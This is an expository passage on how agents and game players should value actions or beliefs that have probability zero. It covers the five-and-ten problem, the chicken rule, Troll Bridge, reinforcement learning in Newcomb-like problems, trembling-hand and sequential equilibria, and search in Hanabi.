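A learner can also avoid excluding the truth by making less specific claims about it. Kusum studies incomplete models, which predict some features of the data and leave the rest open. For example, a model might predict that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, but leave the odd-numbered bits unrestricted. If the odd bits follow no computable rule, no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence correctly, and Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even this simple pattern.

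Kusum proves that a predictor built with a reflective oracle does learn such patterns. The proof constructs a hypothesis that uses the incomplete model for the even bits and the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. The oracle makes the predictor a member of its own hypothesis class, so this hypothesis also belongs to the class and has positive prior weight. The usual bound then limits how far the hypothesis can outperform the predictor in total. Since the two make the same forecasts for the odd bits, the predictor must learn to forecast the even bits well.

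Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, makes each of the agent's hypotheses a convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest. The truth can be far too complex for the agent to describe, as long as it lies within one of the sets. When the agent updates, it also attaches to each distribution a constant for the reward expected in the histories that did not occur, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

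Like pessimism in off-policy evaluation, judging by the worst case makes the agent cautious. Suppose the bridge is on time with probability 0.6 and the engineer knows only that the tunnel's rate is between 0.5 and 0.9. For a single trip, the tunnel's worst case is 0.5, so the van takes the bridge and learns nothing about the tunnel. In a longer problem, the agent may explore if doing so improves the worst case for the whole plan. A set of beliefs can still exclude the truth, however. If the tunnel's true rate is 0.4, the set from 0.5 to 0.9 rules it out just as a zero prior would, and the worst-case guarantee no longer holds.

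## Can an agent evaluate an action it is certain not to take?

An agent that knows its own decision rule may know what it will do, and so give every other option probability zero. Whether it can still compare its options depends on how it calculates their values. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, which isn't possible when the action has probability zero. Causal decision theory avoids this problem by treating the action as an intervention, but it requires a causal model.

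### Evidential and causal value

Evidential decision theory values an action a by the outcomes o that the agent would expect on learning that it had taken a:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

U(o) is the utility of the outcome, a number for how much the agent wants it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* restricts the formula to actions with positive probability, because P(o | a) is undefined when a has probability zero. If the van's program always takes the bridge and assigns probability 1 to doing so, the bridge has a value of 0.6 but the tunnel's value is undefined, so the program can't conclude that the bridge is better.

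Calculating the evidential value of each action can itself make an agent certain not to take one of them. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds £1,000. A reliable predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the agent thinks the prediction is 95 per cent likely to be right, taking only the opaque box has an evidential value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = £950,000, and taking both has a value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = £51,000. An agent that knows it acts on this calculation is then certain that it will take only the opaque box. If it repeats the calculation with that knowledge, the value of taking both boxes is undefined.

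Causal decision theory replaces P(o | a) with P(o | do(a)). In the version that Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use,

P(o | do(a)) = Σs P(s) P(o | s, a)

where s is a hidden state of the world that the action doesn't affect, such as the contents of the opaque box. Taking both boxes adds £1,000 whatever s is, so the causal theory recommends it.

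The probability of the action doesn't appear in this formula. But the last factor, P(o | s, a), would again be 0/0 if the agent had to calculate it from its beliefs about what will happen. The causal model has to supply it as a mechanism, such as "the opaque box keeps its contents whichever boxes the agent takes". The two-coin example showed that different mechanisms can fit the same probabilities, so the agent's beliefs about what will happen cannot determine which mechanism is right.

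*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same requirement in terms of two kinds of supposition. If we suppose that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944, we infer that something stopped Hitler from using them, because we know he didn't. If we ask what would have happened had Germany had them, we conclude that he would probably have used them. Evidential value uses the first kind of supposition and causal value uses the second. The second kind depends on laws of nature and other facts as well as on the agent's probabilities for the two events.

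A program that knows its own code faces a harder question, because its code may make only one output logically possible. Soares and Fallenstein call suppositions about the other outputs counterpossibles. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. If one copy imagines cooperating instead of defecting, it has to decide whether the other copy would cooperate too. A causal graph with separate nodes for the two outputs implies that the other copy wouldn't, while a graph with one node for their shared program implies that it would. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to formalise such reasoning, one using graphs and the other using proof search.

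### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that decides by searching for proofs can choose the worse of two options even when it knows everything about the situation. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain this in *Embedded Agency* (2018) with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. It knows its own code and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the five leads to x dollars, that taking the ten leads to y dollars, and that x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

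The agent takes the five, even though its design looks safe. The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
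2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the ten. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The claim that the ten leads to nothing is a spurious counterfactual, meaning it is true only because the agent never takes the ten. Conditional probability leaves the value of an impossible action undefined, but in this kind of logic every claim about what follows from the action is true, including both "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 1,000".

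The problem comes partly from the agent's design, since the agent takes the ten only if it finds no proof. Another agent might accept the first proof it finds about what both actions lead to, then take the better action. If it checks short proofs first, it will take the ten here, because the correct proof is very short. But MIRI's essay points out that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. The shortest proof may therefore be spurious in a complicated world.

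A little uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces this problem, the same reasoning can still apply within that 95 per cent. Uncertainty about hardware makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but they may not be sensible. Suppose a robot goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Conditional on going right, it is probably broken, so it expects going right to end badly even if the path on the right is good.

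### Bets that never settle

Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that a similar failure can occur in an agent that learns from experience. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on the statements, and the market prices are the probabilities. Programs that bet well gain money and have more influence on later prices.

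Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem, and each time takes the bill with the higher expected value according to this market. One trader starts with most of the money. It bets accurately on what happens if the agent takes the five, and bets that the ten would pay less. The agent therefore takes the five. The bets about the ten were conditional on the agent taking it, so they are void and the trader gets its stake back. It can make the same bets in every later round. A trader that bets correctly on the ten can't profit, because its bets are void as well.

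A commenter on the post proposed keeping the market's probability for each action at or above ε. Another replied that this wouldn't work, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten. The agent with the dogmatic prior in the previous section had the same problem, since it gave the truth positive probability but never took the action that would have revealed it.

Other commenters suggested requiring the market to give probability one to anything already proved. This solves the example, since the payoff from taking the ten is easy to prove. But people want logical inductors for problems where such proofs are too hard to find, and there the market would still have to rely on bets.

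### The chicken rule and exploration

Under the chicken rule, an agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. If the agent proved that it won't take the ten, it would take the ten at once, and what it proved would be false. So if its logic proves only truths, it can never find such a proof. This blocks the spurious argument, which needs to establish that the agent doesn't take the ten.

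*Troll Bridge*, an essay on the decision problem of the same name, lists three relatives of the rule: taking any action to which the agent assigns probability zero, taking any action to which it assigns probability below ε, and taking each action at random with probability ε (epsilon-exploration). The zero-probability rule keeps conditional probabilities defined, while exploration also produces evidence about each action. In Garrabrant's example, an exploring agent occasionally takes the ten, the misleading trader loses money, and the agent eventually takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of rounds.

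Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a separate case and ignore what it learned there when it makes an ordinary choice. Exploring early and then stopping has a similar flaw. As *An environment for studying counterfactuals* explains, the agent later knows it is no longer exploring, so the actions it rejects have probability zero again.

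A commenter on that post objected that exploration is a "hack" in a one-off decision. Trying inferior options makes sense in a repeated problem because the results improve later choices. An agent that chooses once gets no such benefit and would be randomising only to make its formula work. Exploratory actions can also do serious harm.

### When exploring differs from choosing

Garrabrant's deeper objection is that taking an action by exploring can have different consequences from taking it by choice. He changes the payoffs so that the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so it doesn't know when the agent will explore.

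If the agent usually takes the five, the predictor expects the five and the agent gets the large reward. When the agent occasionally explores by taking the ten, the predictor still expects the five, so the agent gets both the large reward and the small one. The agent learns that the ten earns more and starts taking it regularly. The predictor then expects the ten, and the agent no longer gets the large reward. Exploring doesn't correct this, because the predictor doesn't foresee a random five, which therefore earns nothing, so the agent keeps taking the ten. If the predictor could also foresee exploratory choices, taking the five would earn the large reward each time and the agent would learn to take it.

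MIRI's essay gives a more familiar example. A security guard who steals once, at random, might get away with it, because the employer could not have predicted the theft. The guard might learn that stealing is profitable. But an employer who is a good judge of character would never hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy.

### Reinforcement learners in Newcomb-like problems

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), prove that ordinary reinforcement learners have this problem too. They study environments where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In one example, a self-driving car tests a careful and an aggressive style by picking one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so the trial may favour careful driving. Once such cars are common and known to be always careful, other drivers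 may cut them off, making careful driving slower and less safe than the trial suggested.

Their version of Newcomb's problem uses smaller payoffs. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking only the opaque box pays 10 if it is full and nothing if it is empty. Taking both boxes pays 15 if the opaque box is full and 5 if it is empty. The table gives the average payoffs.

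| p | One box | Two boxes | The policy as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking two boxes pays 5 more than taking one in every row, but the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p, so the best policy always takes one box. A learner that estimates the value of each action and shifts towards the one with the higher estimate moves down the table, and its earnings fall from 10 to 5.

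Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy if its value estimates become accurate for all actions and its choices increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take two boxes.

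The estimates become accurate for all actions only if the agent keeps exploring. If it stops, its final policy need only be weakly ratifiable, which means all the actions it still takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition because it takes only one action. An agent that stops exploring can therefore settle on taking one box in Newcomb's problem and earn 10, but it can also settle on a bad action in an ordinary problem, like the van that never tries the tunnel. Continued exploration prevents the second outcome but also makes the best policy in Newcomb's problem unreachable.

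The result depends on the predictor knowing the policy but not the random draw. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor instead guesses the action with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. A learner can then discover from experience that taking one box pays better.

In some problems, a learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it predicts he will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Any deterministic policy earns 0, while a fair coin earns 5 on average and is the only strongly ratifiable policy. An agent that uses epsilon-exploration always gives one action a probability of 1 − ε, so its policy moves further from a fair coin as ε shrinks and never converges. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner never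 converges.

### Choosing a whole policy

An agent can avoid these traps by comparing policies instead of actions. In the table above, it would compare 10 with 5 and choose one box. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent that does this, and report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that it finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent works only for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. Like causal decision theory, it needs a model to supply the missing information, in this case a model of the type of environment it is in.

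An agent that follows updateless decision theory also evaluates whole policies, and does whatever it would have committed to before it received any information. MIRI's essay illustrates this with a card game. Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever her card is high. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she never shows her card.

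Once Alice sees that her card is low, she assigns probability zero to its being high. If she considers only what can still happen, she shows the low card, which reveals what she would have done with a high one. An updateless agent avoids this by keeping its original probabilities for both cards, but it must have foreseen every relevant possibility at the start. Garrabrant adds that nobody knows how to apply the idea to logical inductors, which have no fixed prior for the agent to return to.

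### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule prevents one kind of spurious proof but makes another possible. *Troll Bridge* presents an example by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which is worth 10, while staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". The agent follows these rules:

- If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses.
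- If it gives staying probability zero, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The agent is certain of everything its axioms prove and gives probability zero to everything they refute. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

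1. Suppose Q is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of Q, so it can't have crossed because it expected a higher utility. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent's proof makes it certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, so it stays. It would stay even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 and it thought its logic was almost certainly sound. A sensible agent would instead weigh the small risk that its logic is faulty against the gain of 10 from crossing.

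Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. *Troll Bridge* describes a learning agent that crosses safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then discovers the proof and never crosses by choice again. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does not reason about proofs, will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic. It may fail to cross if it starts with low expectations and meets the troll whenever it explores.

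Some commenters thought the agent was right to expect the troll, because it can cross only if something has gone wrong with its logic. The essay's author replied with a comparison to chess, where a player should work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a madman would make it. Otherwise the player may reject a move for looking insane when their own rejection is the only reason it looks that way.

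A later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), would let an agent's expectations about an action differ from what it can prove about that action. The agent could prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect crossing to be worthwhile, so the proof that it does not cross would fail. The essay drops the assumption that an action's value must follow from logic or conditional probability, and looks instead for a few consistency conditions that separate rational expectations about untaken actions from irrational ones. An agent could meet such conditions and still be wrong about what would happen if it crossed the bridge.

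### Should an agent predict its own choice?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi reject the starting point of these puzzles, arguing that an agent who is still deliberating should not assign any probabilities to its own options. Levi called this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), sets out two of their arguments.

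The first assumes that probabilities are linked to betting rates. Suppose a driver values taking the bridge £5 more than taking the tunnel. A bet costs £36 and returns £40 if the driver takes the tunnel. The £4 gain is too small to change the driver's mind, so the driver declines. If the bet costs £360 and returns £400, the gain is £40, so the driver accepts and takes the tunnel. The odds are the same, and the driver's answer depends only on the size of the gain. The bets therefore reveal no probability for the tunnel.

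The second argument is that an agent has no use for the probabilities of its own choices. To compare its options, it only needs to know what each would lead to.

Rabinowicz disputes both arguments. He also separates a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent gives none of its options probability zero or one, from the strong thesis that it gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would suffice to keep the evidential formula defined, and the chicken rule in effect builds it into a program. In his reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi calls Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis false and argues that deliberation excludes prediction.

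Under the strong thesis, P(a) has no value at all, so the evidential formula still fails because it divides by P(a). An agent could still have a value for P(o | a) by treating conditional probability as basic, as Hájek proposed in 2003. But in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the strong thesis. He answers arguments for it from agency, betting and decision theory, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options.

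James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that the betting argument relies on a poor way of measuring belief. He agreed that beliefs about one's own acts do not help to justify a choice, but argued that people need them to reach a decision and carry it out. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) that much of this dispute is about words, since deliberation excludes prediction if a probability is defined as a disposition to bet, but not if it is defined more broadly.

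For a computer program, this is partly an engineering question, because a designer can choose whether the program models its own output. Without such a model, the program does not assign probability zero to the actions it won't take, but it also loses information about other agents that work the same way.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues keep the self-model and require it to have full support. Their agent predicts its own actions and observations with a single mixture of hypotheses about universes that include the agent. It evaluates each action by conditioning the mixture on that action, as evidential decision theory recommends.

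They chose the evidential approach for two reasons. It lets an agent facing a copy of itself treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate. It also resembles current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

The choice requires what the paper calls a grain of uncertainty, meaning that the mixture must give positive probability to every possible history of actions and observations. Otherwise, the best policy may be undefined, because some policies would lead to histories for which the mixture makes no predictions. Everitt and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2015. They required the agent's model to give every action positive probability even though the agent's policy was deterministic, and acknowledged that the model then does not match reality.

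Meulemans and colleagues note that including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to provide the small amount of uncertainty needed. The resulting predictions are defined, but they can still be poor. Suppose the van's program has only two hypotheses and assigns them equal probability at the start. In the first, the van always takes the bridge and is on time with probability 0.6. In the second, coin tosses determine both the route and whether the van is on time.

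After 20 mornings on the bridge, 12 of them on time, the first hypothesis is about 1.6 million times as probable as the second. The program gives the tunnel a probability of about one in three million, so the evidential formula is defined. But the first hypothesis rules out the tunnel, so conditional on taking it, the program is certain that the second is true. It then expects the van to be on time with probability 0.5 in the tunnel and on every later morning. This is lower than the 0.6 it expects on the bridge, so it stays with the bridge, even if the van would be on time nine days in ten in the tunnel. The robot that expected to be broken if it went right made the same mistake.

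A wider set of hypotheses would include universes in which the program takes the tunnel for ordinary reasons, and its estimate would then depend on the weight given to those universes. More experience of the bridge doesn't correct the estimate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the self-model converges to the agent's actual policy if the mixture contains a grain of truth. If the agent is deterministic, the probability that the self-model assigns to any action the agent doesn't take therefore approaches zero without reaching it.

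Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent, keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. Each hypothesis about the environment specifies what would follow from every action, so every action has a defined value, even one the agent is certain not to take. But because the two sets of beliefs are separate, the agent's choice gives it no evidence about what a copy of itself will do.

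## What should a player believe after a move that had probability zero?

A shopkeeper who is certain that a van will use the bridge can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe if it comes out of the tunnel instead, because Bayes' rule is undefined when the observed event had probability zero. Game theorists call this an off-path event, meaning that it has probability zero if all players follow their strategies. They can't ignore such events, because a player's beliefs after a surprising move affect how that player would respond, and the expected response determines whether the move is worth making.

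### A game with one surprise

Player 1 chooses Out, Left or Right. Out ends the game. Otherwise player 2 learns only that player 1 did not choose Out, and has to guess whether the choice was Left or Right. Player 2 wins £1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Player 1's winnings are as follows.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 guesses Left | Player 2 guesses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | £2 | £2 |
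| Left | £3 | £1 |
| Right | £1 | £0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses Left and player 2 guesses Left. In another, player 1 chooses Out because player 2 would guess Right. Player 2 never has to guess in that equilibrium, so planning to guess Right does not lower player 2's payoff.

Whether the plan makes sense depends on what player 2 would believe on being asked to guess. Player 2 should guess Left if its probability is above 1/2 and Right if it is below. But if player 1 is certain to choose Out, Bayes' rule gives

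P(Left | not Out) = P(Left) / (P(Left) + P(Right)) = 0 / (0 + 0).

Playing the game many times doesn't help, because player 1 always chooses Out and nobody sees a guess. *Payoff information and self confirming equilibrium* studies self-confirming equilibria, in which players need to be right only about what actually happens. In such an equilibrium, player 1 could keep choosing Out because they expect player 2 to guess Right, even though player 2 would guess Left.

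### Trembling hands

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed that strategies should be sensible in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is a part of a game that can stand as a game of its own. Player 2's guess doesn't start a subgame, because player 2 doesn't know which move player 1 made. Suppose player 2 had a third reply that cost both players £5 whatever player 1 had chosen. The threat of this reply would lead player 1 to choose Out, and it would pass Selten's test although player 2 would never want to carry it out.

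Selten's (1975) *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* therefore introduced a stricter test. It supposes that players' hands tremble, so that they make every possible choice with at least some small probability. A perfect equilibrium is the limit of a sequence of equilibria of these perturbed games as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one.

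The trembles restore full support, so player 2's belief is defined at every step before the limit. But the limit of that belief depends on how fast the probability of each mistake goes to zero.

| Probability of each mistake | Belief in Left, ε = 0.1 | Belief in Left, ε = 0.001 | Limit | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ε, Right ε² | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1 | Left |
| Left ε², Right ε | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0 | Right |
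| Left ε, Right ε | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

In all three rows, player 1 chooses Out with a probability that approaches one. The rows differ only in the ratio between two numbers that approach zero, and that ratio determines player 2's guess.

Out passes Selten's test because the second row supports it. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* explains that an equilibrium passes if at least one model of rare errors has an equilibrium close to it. An equilibrium that fails is therefore a bad prediction under any theory of rare mistakes. The £5 threat fails because no belief makes it worth carrying out. An equilibrium may pass only under a very strange theory of mistakes.

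### Sequential equilibrium

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) made beliefs an explicit part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium specifies the players' strategies and what each player would believe at every point where they might have to move. Every decision must be optimal given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every choice has positive probability.

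In this game, consistency does not rule out any belief. Mistakes with probabilities 3ε and ε give a belief of 0.75, and other ratios give every other value between 0 and 1. Out is therefore part of a sequential equilibrium as long as player 2 gives Left a probability of at most 1/2.

Selten's test is slightly stricter than Kreps and Wilson's. Kreps and Wilson require a player's reply to be best in the limit, as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero, while Selten also requires it to be best when those probabilities are still positive. Suppose player 2 can also choose a hedge that pays £1 after Left and 50p after Right. If player 1 always chooses Left, the hedge and the guess "Left" both pay £1, so either can be part of a sequential equilibrium. But if there is any chance of Right, the hedge is better, so the guess fails Selten's test.

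This example needs an exact tie. Pimienta and Shen show in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that the two concepts coincide in generic games, which roughly means all games except those with special coincidences among the payoffs. Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that, in games with several moves, even Selten's concept can permit strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Players there guard against their own future mistakes as well as other people's, which can make an inferior plan look safe.

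Player 2 could justify the belief without any trembles by concluding that player 1 had been using some other strategy all along, such as choosing Left 60 per cent of the time and Right 40 per cent. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that some consistent beliefs cannot be justified by a single conjecture of this kind about the opponents' strategies, contrary to a claim by Kreps and Wilson. They also found that this kind of justification can conflict with sequential rationality, because a player who decides that an opponent has been following a different strategy has little reason to expect the original one for the rest of the game.

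### When costly mistakes are rarer

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) restricts the trembles. If one strategy is worse for a player than another, the player must use the worse one at most ε times as often, where ε is a small number. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is also perfect in Selten's sense when his definition is applied to the table of strategies and payoffs.

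In the game above, player 1 gets less from Right than from Left whatever player 2 guesses. Right is therefore the worse mistake, so player 2 assigns Left a probability of at least 1/(1 + ε), which approaches one as ε goes to zero. Player 2 then guesses Left, and player 1 does better with Left than with Out. This rules out the equilibrium that relied on player 2 guessing Right.

This depends on people making a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. That is plausible for a careful player, but not for a machine whose faults are unrelated to the payoffs, such as a cable that sometimes sends the wrong signal.

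An opponent can also exploit beliefs about mistakes. Suppose the payoffs change so that Left always pays player 1 £1, while Right pays £5 if player 2 guesses Left and nothing otherwise. If player 2 plans to guess Right, choosing Left by mistake loses player 1 less money than choosing Right, so player 2 should believe player 1 chose Left, and guess Left. But then player 1 would choose Right on purpose, and player 2 would take it for an accidental Left. In the only proper equilibrium, player 1 stays Out and player 2 plans to guess Left with probability 1/5. The two mistakes then lose player 1 the same amount, so properness doesn't restrict their relative probability, and player 2 can believe each has probability exactly 1/2.

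### Conditional probability without division

Player 2 can also keep the zero and have a belief about what follows from it. This requires treating conditional probability as basic, an approach that Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, with a hint in Keynes. The usual axioms are essentially those of Alfréd Rényi from 1955:

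1. P(U | U) = 1.
2. Given U, the probabilities of events that can't happen together add up.
3. If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

Let U be all three choices, X be "not Out" and V be Left. The third axiom then becomes 0 = P(Left | not Out) × 0. Any value of P(Left | not Out) satisfies this equation, so player 2 may assign it one, such as 0.8.

The axioms still connect beliefs about different surprises. Suppose player 1 had another option, Middle, and player 2's beliefs given "not Out" were 0.5 for Left, 0.3 for Middle and 0.2 for Right. If player 2 then learned that the choice wasn't Middle either, player 2 would have to assign Left a probability of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

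Popper functions add requirements about which events a person can condition on. For example, anyone who can condition on an event must also be able to condition on any larger one. Some game theorists drop this requirement and define beliefs only given what players might actually learn.

Myerson showed in 1986 that with finitely many outcomes, a system of conditional probabilities defined for every possible event is a limit of full-support distributions. Using trembles and treating conditional probabilities as basic therefore allow the same beliefs in a case like this one, but the second approach doesn't need to assume that players make mistakes. The approaches also differ when there are several players, because Kreps and Wilson's trembles are independent across players, while a system of conditional probabilities allows one player's unexpected moves to be correlated with another's.

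### Lexicographic beliefs

Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proposed another representation in 1991. A lexicographic probability system is a list of distributions in order of importance. Player 2 might hold:

- a main hypothesis, in which player 1 chooses Out with probability 1
- a reserve hypothesis, in which player 1 chooses Left with probability 0.8 and Right with probability 0.2.

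When an event occurs, player 2 discards every distribution that gave it probability zero and conditions the others on it as usual. After "not Out", only the reserve distribution is left, so player 2 assigns probability 0.8 to Left.

The list also helps player 2 plan. Under the main hypothesis, player 2 won't have to guess, so before the game both guesses have an expected payoff of zero. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them, but a lexicographic one uses the reserve hypothesis to break the tie and plans to guess Left.

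Lists can express preferences that conditional probabilities can't. In an example from Halpern, restated here with a coin, the main distribution makes heads and tails equally likely and the reserve gives heads probability one. A person with these beliefs prefers a £1 bet on heads to a £1 bet on tails, but would switch to tails if that bet paid £1.01. A list's distributions must not overlap like this if it is to match conditional probabilities. Peter Hammond showed in 1994 that non-overlapping lists and conditional probabilities are equivalent if there are finitely many outcomes and one can condition on any possible event.

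Infinitesimals provide a third way to represent the same belief. If ε is an infinitesimal, player 2 can give Out a probability of 1 − ε, Left 0.8ε and Right 0.2ε. Given "not Out", the probability of Left is 0.8ε/ε, which is exactly 0.8. The earlier objection that ordinary evidence can't raise an infinitesimal prior to a non-infinitesimal probability doesn't apply here, because the evidence itself has infinitesimal probability.

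Halpern proves that with finitely many outcomes, lists and infinitesimals can represent the same rankings of bets. With infinitely many outcomes, infinitesimals are more general. Halpern argues that this matters even for finite games, because fully describing what players might believe about one another requires an infinite set. For the guessing game, however, the choice among the three representations makes no difference, since all of them can represent 0.8 but none provides a reason to prefer it to 0.2.

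### An empty list of hands in Hanabi

The problem arises in practice when programs play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends a token to give another player a hint about their hand. The team scores up to 25 points by building five stacks of cards in order.

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, improved existing programs by letting them search during the game. All players know a deterministic strategy, the blueprint. A searching player reasons as follows:

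1. List every hand that I might hold.
2. For each hand, work out what my partner, who can see it, would have done under the blueprint.
3. If that differs from what my partner did, set the hand's probability to zero.
4. Simulate games with the remaining hands, and make the move with the best average score.

This works as long as the partner follows the blueprint. If the partner is also searching and makes a different move, step 3 always eliminates the true hand, because the blueprint prescribes another move for that hand. If the blueprint prescribes the observed move for other hands on the list, the player continues with a false belief and no warning. Otherwise, the list is empty and the player's belief is 0/0.

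Lerer and colleagues mainly avoid the problem by preventing surprises. Either only one player searches, or each player reproduces the other's search exactly, including the random numbers, and so knows the other's actual strategy. They also tried letting both players search independently, adding some uncertainty to each player's model of the other so that the list never became empty. The table gives average two-player scores with SmartBot, a handwritten program, as the blueprint.

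| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No search | 22.99 |
| One player searches | 24.21 |
| Both search and reproduce each other's search | 24.48 |
| Both search independently, departing from the blueprint for any expected gain | 14.41 |
| Both search independently, departing only for an expected gain of at least 0.2 points | 24.18 |

The last two rows use an uncertainty of 0.05, the smallest value tested, and larger values lowered the score at every threshold. Restoring full support made the players' beliefs well defined, but the team did far worse than with no search until the players also agreed to make unexpected moves less often.

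A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a player assumes that the partner picks one of 20 moves at random 5 per cent of the time and otherwise follows the blueprint. If the blueprint prescribes the partner's move for none of the possible hands, every hand's probability is multiplied by 0.0025, so the player learns nothing about the hand. But if the blueprint prescribes the move for a wrong hand, that hand's probability rises by a factor of about 380 relative to the true hand's.

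Reproducing the partner's search works better, but it took about 90 core-hours per game (hours of work for one processor core), compared with two when only one player searched. It also requires the partners to run identical software.

### Interpreting every move as random

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) wanted to train agents that could play with strangers. Their agents interpret all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, but expect future moves to come from the policy they are learning, π₁. If π₀ picks moves uniformly at random, no move has probability zero. A hint that a card is green then means only that the card is green, not, say, that it is safe to play. In the guessing game, a player 2 who reasoned like this would assign Left and Right probability 1/2 each, as with equal trembles.

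The convergence guarantee for the simplest version of the training explicitly assumes full support, meaning that π₀ gives every action positive probability after every history. Even so, random players hardly ever reach the positions that good players reach. With 20 moves to choose from, the chance of any particular sequence of ten is about one in ten trillion. Hu and colleagues therefore train a neural network to guess the hidden cards as if the earlier moves had been random.

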